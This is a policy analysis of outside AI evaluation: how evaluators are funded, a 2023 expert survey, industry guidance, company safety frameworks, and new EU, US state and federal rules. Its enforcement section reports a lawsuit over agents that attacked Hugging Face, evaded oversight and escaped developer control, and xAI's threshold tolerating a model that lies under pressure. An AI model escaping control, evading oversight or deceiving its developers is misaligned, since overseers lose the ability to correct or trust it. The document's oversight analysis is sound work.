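Outside evaluators are small compared with the companies they examine. CNBC describes the sector as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. METR, one of the best funded, says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. By comparison, Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture. Because there are so few qualified groups, the same ones appear repeatedly. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight.

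Evaluators have roughly four possible sources of money, each with a drawback. Direct payment from developers can provide a lot of money quickly, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the companies they examine. Donations have kept METR free of company money, but they depend on a small number of wealthy people, some of whom may have stakes in AI. A pooled fund would collect money from all developers and distribute it through a separate body. Government money would remove the companies' financial influence altogether, but officials might cut it if they disliked a finding or wanted AI development to go faster.

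In their case for independent funding, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. Research on financial auditing suggests that such incentives bias findings in favour of management even without outright fraud. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for Accenture, which likewise combines evaluation with other business for the same client. (Accenture was itself once Andersen's consulting arm, but separated from it before Enron collapsed.)

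Koivula and Tlaie cite Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect products from cars to medical devices, as a positive example. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded what became the first TÜV, an association that inspected and insured boilers. TÜV shows that an industry can pay for credible inspection of itself. But the boiler owners had a strong reason to want strict inspectors, because an explosion would wreck their factories and their association insured the losses. AI developers would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have less reason to fund inspectors who might delay a launch.

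A pooled fund would help most if the companies paying into it did not control how it spent the money. Bank supervision is one model. National banks in the United States pay fees to their regulator, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate their pay. A similar body for AI could assign evaluators to developers and rotate them every few years, so that no group came to depend on one company.

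Funding reform would not remove every conflict of interest. Evaluators often hire people from AI companies, who may still own shares they can't yet sell, and their staff may hope to work for a developer later. Rules on share ownership and cooling-off periods could reduce both problems, but in such a small field they would also exclude some of the most qualified people. A developer can also still turn away the evaluator that the fund sends, unless a law or a binding agreement requires access.

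## How does a practice come to be accepted as best practice?

When critics complained that OpenAI's outside evaluators had too little access, the company replied that no standards yet existed for such work. Researchers can help create standards by surveying experts, companies by agreeing on guidance or making public promises, standards bodies by writing formal documents, and outsiders by grading the companies. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) describes a simple sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and governments turn the standards into law, though these steps often overlap.

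### The 2023 expert survey

That paper reports a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, its researchers asked 92 experts for their views on 50 statements, and 51 of the experts replied. About half of them (25) worked at AI companies, and most of the rest were academics or worked for think tanks and non-profits.

Each statement described something an "AGI lab" should do, with AGI (artificial general intelligence) meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), or said they didn't know. On average, 85.2 percent agreed with a statement and 4.6 percent disagreed. A majority supported every statement except one, that companies should notify each other before releasing powerful models.

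The table shows the results on outside testing and security. Some statements were optional, so fewer people answered them.

| What companies should do | Answers | Strongly agreed | Agreed in total | Mean, company staff | Mean, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits before release | 51 | 84.3% | 98.0% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Commission external red teams before release | 51 | 82.4% | 98.0% | 1.76 | 1.73 |
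| Run bug bounties | 51 | 54.9% | 94.1% | 1.62 | 1.36 |
| Commission third-party audits of their governance | 37 | 45.9% | 86.5% | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Have a plan for security incidents | 39 | 79.5% | 97.4% | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Protect themselves against espionage | 38 | 71.1% | 97.4% | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| Share security information with each other | 38 | 52.6% | 92.1% | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| Eventually match or exceed intelligence agencies' security | 51 | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.28 | 1.59 |
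| Require two people for critical decisions | 38 | 52.6% | 84.2% | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Check the backgrounds of directors and key staff | 38 | 50.0% | 81.6% | 1.62 | 1.17 |
| Contain dangerous models, for example on isolated networks | 51 | 52.9% | 80.4% | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| Comply with information security standards | 51 | 60.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| Track all copies of powerful models' weights | 39 | 46.2% | 76.9% | 1.35 | 1.38 |

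Only one respondent disagreed with external red-teaming, and only one with third-party model audits. Support for complying with security standards was lower, partly because seven people answered "I don't know". The researchers suspect that giving specific standards as examples confused some respondents.

Across the whole list, company staff were more supportive (a mean of 1.54) than civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16). They were less supportive of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.36 against 1.91) and of notifying a government before release (0.55 against 1.23). But they were much more supportive of letting competitors' researchers examine their models (1.22 against 0.25), so their answers don't fit a simple preference for rules they would administer themselves over outside constraints. None of the differences on individual statements was statistically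 significant, so any of them could be due to chance.

### What the survey's critics say

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, asked two reviewers to assess the paper. Both rated it highly but had doubts about what the agreement meant, according to *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025).

The first reviewer worried that the sample contained too many people who already supported strict safety rules. The researchers had chosen experts with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. The participant list in *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' summary of the results, suggests a further imbalance. Of the 33 people who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Nobody outside the project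 can check whether the 18 anonymous respondents evened this out.

The second reviewer pointed out that some of the statements came from what companies already did or planned to do. External red-teaming, for instance, was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so their staff were likely to approve of it. This weakens the results for established practices but doesn't explain all the results. In 2023, no company's security matched an intelligence agency's, yet 88 percent of respondents thought companies should eventually reach that level.

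The most damaging criticism of the survey is that its statements were too abstract. The first reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red-teaming or audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to finish the survey, or about 15 seconds per statement, so few can have thought hard about the costs. Schuett and colleagues accepted that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement, but considered abstract statements useful for identifying practices that others could then work out in detail.

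The 2023 survey also didn't ask for reasons. A later expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), partly fills this gap. Multiple experts again supported third-party audits before release, as good general practice for every kind of risk. But several warned that many risks had no standard test, that audits could be flawed or biased, and that tests before release were a limited guide to what would happen afterwards. Some doubted that governments had the expertise to audit well, and one said that audits could be burdensome and slow innovation. Support for audits therefore seems real, but the experts had serious reservations that a five-point scale could not record.

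### How much is enough?

Even unanimous agreement that a practice is good would not establish how much of it a company should do. In 2025, outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and more than five weeks with Grok-4, yet both developers could truthfully say they had followed the practice that 98 percent of the experts endorsed.

To choose between one week of red-teaming and five, a company has to know how many more flaws testers would find in the extra four weeks, how much harm those flaws could do, and what it would lose by launching later. The first week may be worth far more than the fifth, because testers tend to find the easy flaws first. An expert who supports red-teaming has said only that some testing is better than none, so two experts who both "strongly agree" with it could still disagree about whether to delay a particular launch.

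Survey respondents agreed that companies' security should "eventually" match that of intelligence agencies, but one person may have meant within two years and another when AGI is close. The researchers acknowledged that they had not specified when companies should adopt any of the practices. The experts RAND consulted a year later disagreed sharply on a more precise question: how many people should have access to model weights.

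A better survey would have respondents say how much a company should give up for each practice. For example, they could say how long it should delay a model that might help novices make a biological weapon, or what share of its staff should work on security. Their answers would probably vary much more, but they would be far more useful to someone writing a rule.

### Guidance from the companies themselves

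The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, defined red-teaming in 2023 and has since written guidance on many other topics. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

The Forum bases its guidance on its members' publications and on interviews and workshops with their experts. It has also set up standing groups of specialists from member companies, including one on hacking risks, to establish best practices and a shared understanding of the threats. It promises to include outside views "where possible".

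Its July 2024 brief on security mostly recommends established principles of computer security:

- several layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose everything
- the minimum access each person needs to do their job
- two or more administrators for critical tasks
- encryption of model weights in storage and in transit
- penetration tests, bug bounties and programmes to detect insider threats
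- independent security audits, even where no rule requires them

The Forum's brief gives sensible advice, but most of it does not specify how strong a defence should be. RAND had specified two independent layers of defence for SL3 and four for SL4, whereas the Forum recommends "multiple layers" without naming the attacker they should stop. The brief also omits keeping fewer copies of the weights and using confidential computing, two of the measures that RAND had called urgent two months earlier. The Forum warned that its recommendations were a starting point and might not apply to every company. It promised more detailed briefs, but none of the titles it has published since is specifically about protecting weights.

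The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is much more detailed. It divides outsiders' work into three functions:

- **Confirmation.** Outsiders check the company's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions.
- **Robustness.** Outsiders apply their own methods, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would.
- **Supplementation.** Outsiders provide skills that the company lacks, such as expertise in biological weapons.

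The report is a good guide to what each kind of work can miss. For instance, repeating a test exposes mistakes in how the company ran it, while reviewing the method shows whether the test measures the right thing. A biology test might measure general knowledge of microbes and reveal little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The report is far more cautious about what companies ought to do. It recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", leaves the timing and depth to developers, and says they should provide only the minimum information necessary. It also says "open-ended" assessment can involve the company's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the internal testing teams. The Forum says it is describing current and emerging practices, because prescribed standards do not yet exist.

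The people who write this kind of guidance know what works inside an AI company, so they are less likely than outsiders to demand a test that nobody can run. But members have a conflict of interest when they write rules they will have to follow. If they write down only what they all already do, a practice that none of them uses will never become "best practice", however valuable it might be. A company that finds a measure too expensive can also press for weaker wording.

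Self-interest can also favour strict rules, since large companies might support expensive requirements that smaller competitors could not afford. Some of the vagueness may have legal causes. Participants at a workshop that accompanied the 2023 survey said that competition law could limit cooperation between companies, and that a company's disclosures about risks could become evidence in lawsuits against it. A recommendation that most members did not yet follow would be the best evidence that the Forum was putting safety ahead of their convenience.

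### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included internal and external security testing of AI systems before release, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). Others covered the security of model weights and ways for outsiders to report flaws.

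Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. Weight security had the lowest average of any commitment, at 22.9 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on it, at 66.7 percent each. Outside reporting of flaws averaged 34.4 percent. By contrast, the companies whose models produce media such as images averaged 83.9 percent on measures that help people identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.

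The low score for weight security is hard to interpret. As noted in the study, a company might have excellent defences but say little about them because details would help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to outside reporting, where the commitment was mainly to reward people who report flaws, because a bounty that nobody has heard of will attract few reports. The companies were therefore probably neglecting that commitment in 2025.

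Sixteen companies signed the second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains, the companies promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and say what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

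The signatories also promised that, before the next summit in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. In November 2025, eight of the 20 had still not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

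Publishing a framework is also weak evidence that a company is keeping its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. Many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had done it.

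One remedy is a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews. A review can reveal that a company has broken its commitments, but a company can pass even if those commitments are inadequate.

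Companies can also rewrite their pledges. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some said their decision would depend on what competitors did. They argue reasonably that a lone pause might achieve little, but that was just as true when they made the pledges. A company sacrifices nothing by making a pledge when no model is near the threshold, so the pledge is poor evidence of what the company will do once keeping it requires a sacrifice.

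### Workshops and formal standards

An expert workshop can make people set priorities, which the 2023 survey did not. For their 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues had 14 participants from industry, government and civil society score the importance of possible areas of work. Seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. The researchers then calculated each area's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort it would take and how much others were already doing.

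Protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems ranked seventh for importance. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and technical security standards ranked seventh. The results suggest that informed people see the lack of agreed methods as a serious gap, though a different group of 14 might well have produced a different order.

Three of the researchers, including the lead author, also had a conflict of interest because they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI developers. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the company could profit if developers adopt the recommendations. The researchers disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured Irregular. These safeguards help, and there are good reasons besides this study to want red-teaming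 standards, but its exact rankings deserve little weight.

Formal standards bodies try to limit such influence by involving many parties and inviting public comment. Ordinary computer security already has many standards, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends several, including ISO 27001 for managing information security and a NIST guide to developing generative AI software securely. A company that adopts one gets a detailed list that an outsider can check its practices against.

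The main drawback is that standards take time to write, while AI changes quickly. Participants in the 2023 workshop also said that the field lacked agreed criteria for judging audits and dangerous-capability evaluations, which a committee needs to write a precise rule. The industry can still try to shape a formal standard. In September 2025, the Forum submitted comments on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. A general security standard can also create false confidence, because a company could follow ISO 27001 carefully and still be unable to stop an attack by a determined state.

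### Grading the companies

Ratings work by embarrassing companies that fall behind. The Future of Life Institute based the summer 2026 edition of its index on evidence about nine companies, collected up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the results overall and in the two areas most relevant to outside testing and company promises.

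| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

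The index covers outside testing fairly well. Three of its 37 indicators cover external safety testing before release, independent review of a company's own evaluations, and bug bounties. OpenAI narrowly led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

But none of the 37 is specifically about whether a company can protect its model weights. Promises about security may affect the grade for safety frameworks, but a company with a good framework and badly defended servers could still do well. The omission is understandable because outsiders have little public evidence about security, but readers should not treat the index as a measure of security.

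The grades also depend on the judgement of the panel's experts, who each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. These indicators measure openness and a policy position, and neither is direct evidence of safe practice. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not.

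An index like this one can still change what companies do, because each company can see from it what would improve its grade. Google DeepMind, for example, could establish independent audits and make clear who has the power to stop a launch. But a company may also publish the documents graders look for without changing much else.

### Copying other companies

Safety frameworks spread largely through imitation. METR proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, and Magic, a small coding company, followed in July, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The Seoul commitments drew on the first three frameworks, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, and turned what a few companies were trying into something 20 had promised to do. By late 2025, at least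 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Copying a practice is quick and lets later companies learn from earlier ones. But wide adoption is weak evidence that a practice works, because companies may copy a competitor to look responsible or because governments have begun to expect the practice. A weaker practice can spread in the same way, as seems to have happened when companies retreated from pause pledges.

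METR's *Common Elements* is the best source on which practices the companies have copied. The first version, from August 2024, compared three policies. The December 2025 version compares 12 and counts how many contain each of nine elements. All 12 include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight say when the company would halt development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, without which a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

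These counts overstate the agreement because a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed plan. The passages METR quotes on weight security differ greatly.

| Company | Whom the security should stop | What the passage promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies | Independent tests by expert red teams and audits of a sample of controls |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model; uses RAND's levels | SL2 for most thresholds, SL3 for models that accelerate AI research |
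| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Restricted access, encrypted weights and advanced red-teaming |
| xAI | A motivated non-state attacker | Says that suitable standards are already in place |
| OpenAI | Not named | Practices in six areas, such as access management and auditing |
| Meta | Not named | Access for a few experts, and protection as far as "commercially practicable" |
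| Nvidia | Not named | Access for essential staff and "rigorous security protocols" |

The companies largely agree that fewer people should have access to the weights of more dangerous models. They have little in common on how strong the defences should be, beyond a shared heading. An outsider could check whether Microsoft encrypts its weights, but could not say what would break Nvidia's promise to be "rigorous". Meta's wording lets it decide how much security it can afford.

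A precisely worded standard can still be lenient. Under xAI's policy, a model meets the numerical limit for release if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether it lies under pressure.

Developers have converged most on which abilities are dangerous. Most of the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 describe almost the same biological threshold, at which a model could help someone with only basic scientific training make a weapon. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for people with low to medium resources. But at that point Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates, while Anthropic's policy requires protection against them. Two companies could therefore test the same model and agree that it is dangerous, but protect it from theft by quite different kinds of attackers.

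## What do laws and governments now require?

No law in the European Union or the United States yet specifies which attackers a frontier developer must keep out, or how long outsiders must test a model before release. Most of the new laws require a company to describe its own precautions and follow them. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements, though one of its orders led Anthropic to withdraw a model for almost three weeks.

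| Instrument | Who is covered | Security | Outside testing | Enforcement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Adversarial testing; the code of practice adds outside evaluators | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
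| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow an approach to protecting unreleased weights | Publish and follow an approach to using outsiders | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California, but "in detail" | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
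| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus an annual independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer models with advanced hacking skills | Rules for the government's handling of models | Government access for up to 30 days | None | June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | No explicit promise about theft | An outside auditor or evaluator | None | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
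| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers of developer | Large developers publish and follow a framework | Annual audit; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Commerce Department could suspend a model | Still a bill |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 55 requires the company to test the model adversarially, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it adequately against cyberattack. The Act does not define "adequate". A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

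On security, each signatory must set a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring a level of security. Anthropic could have difficulty meeting it, because its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The code also lists supporting measures, such as background checks on staff and a register of every place where the weights are stored. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

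The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks. A company can skip this step only if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal because so few groups can do the work.

### Three states, one template

California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly the same law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. OpenAI supports using this shared model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

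California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. One is how the company protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff, though the list does not include algorithmic insights. Another is how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

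For each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

The main change from the voluntary frameworks is that a large developer must now follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But these rules give a company a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. A company is also allowed to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

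The state reporting rules have a large gap, because all three laws count a theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for years, and the developer would not have to tell the state. When an incident does qualify, California gives developers 15 days to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days.

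California also protects employees who handle serious safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, including those embedded at the company.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed went further than the current law. It would have required reasonable cybersecurity and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with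 California's disclosure model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the system, with large developers each paying a proportional share of its cost. The office can write rules and consider new reporting requirements. This may let New York ask for more detail as the technology changes, although the act does not clearly give the office power to set a minimum level of security.

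### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

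The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. From 1 January 2028, a large developer hires an auditor each year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety.
2. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the findings.
3. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
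4. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail.
5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The law lets a developer require the auditor to work on its premises and lets it restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These are reasonable protections for trade secrets, but a developer that used all of them could make it very hard for an auditor to check a long technical record. State officials can also ask for the report, but the developer may make the same kinds of redactions as in the public version.

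The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether the ban would cover a joint business like the one Accenture has with Anthropic. A court or the attorney general may have to decide.

A company that promises little in its framework can still pass the audit, as it can the voluntary compliance reviews. But the audit should expose a company that does much less than it promises, which outsiders cannot now reliably detect.

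### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can submit a model for assessment against a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly set this period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

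By its own terms, the order creates no licensing system. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that it also subjects government testers to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. These rules matter because a government agency with early access to several companies' best models would itself be a target for spies.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers or what counts as passing.

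In practice, the system has not been entirely voluntary. Ten days after the order, a compulsory export control took Claude Fable 5 offline. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then went through a two-week restricted release. About 100 organisations had early access, and the government published no criteria for choosing them.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser with ties to OpenAI, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with a broad release, so it would keep refusing. Both models were later released, so that prediction was too strong. But Ball is right that a company can't prepare for a requirement that nobody has stated.

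### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord has no penalties and no supervising agency.

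The Accord covers what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems. It does not explicitly mention protecting model weights or research from theft, so a company could keep every promise in it and still have poor information security.

The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards for them to check. They could use that month to help make the standards testable, but the Accord does not give them that role.

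The Accord may already have had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had promised outside access before the Accord, so it might have made those agreements anyway.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the US House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Transformer, the bill would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. Larger developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and have an annual compliance audit. The largest would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Licensing could exclude auditors who are incompetent or too close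 to the companies, whereas the Illinois law excludes them only in general terms.

The bill would let the commerce secretary, but not the president or any other department, suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would replace improvised measures like the Fable order with a defined procedure. But "imminent" is a strict standard, and a model with badly protected weights might not meet it until someone was already stealing them.

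The bill would also block state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Several analysts pointed out that the state laws would lapse before the federal system was ready. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, developers could temporarily have fewer duties than they do now.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law that makes frontier developers submit models for testing. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, so a company can refuse access or launch a model before the institute finishes testing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

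China has had binding rules since August 2023. Companies whose public chatbots or similar services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. "Security" here largely means control over the service's output, including on politics. The rules are stricter than American ones because a company needs clearance before launch, but they were not designed to prevent theft of model weights or to test whether a model would escape a sandbox.

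### Enforcement so far

Governments have had little time to enforce any of these laws. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and the European Commission could not fine frontier developers until August.

The most important case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, the first suit by a state over such attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that its conduct created a public nuisance. His office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*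 (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The attack would probably count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only through the clause about models that deceive their own developer, because nobody is known to have been hurt and no reported damage comes close to $1 billion. Even if it counts, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur it. Bonta instead wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

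A lawsuit can also uncover things that invited evaluators cannot. For example, a court could order OpenAI to hand over records of the warnings before the attack, which METR and Redwood did not examine. But Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own published findings about models evading oversight, so other developers may decide to publish less, as participants in the 2023 best-practice workshop feared.

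Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their disclosures about escaped agents. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. The AI Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the Act therefore does not apply to the incidents. The exclusion does not extend to testing "in real-world conditions", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers a test that reached the real world by accident.

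### Disclosing, being tested and meeting a level

A hypothetical company has a model that could help novices make a biological weapon. It protects the weights only to SL2, as its published framework discloses, and SL2 is not meant to stop criminal gangs or insiders.

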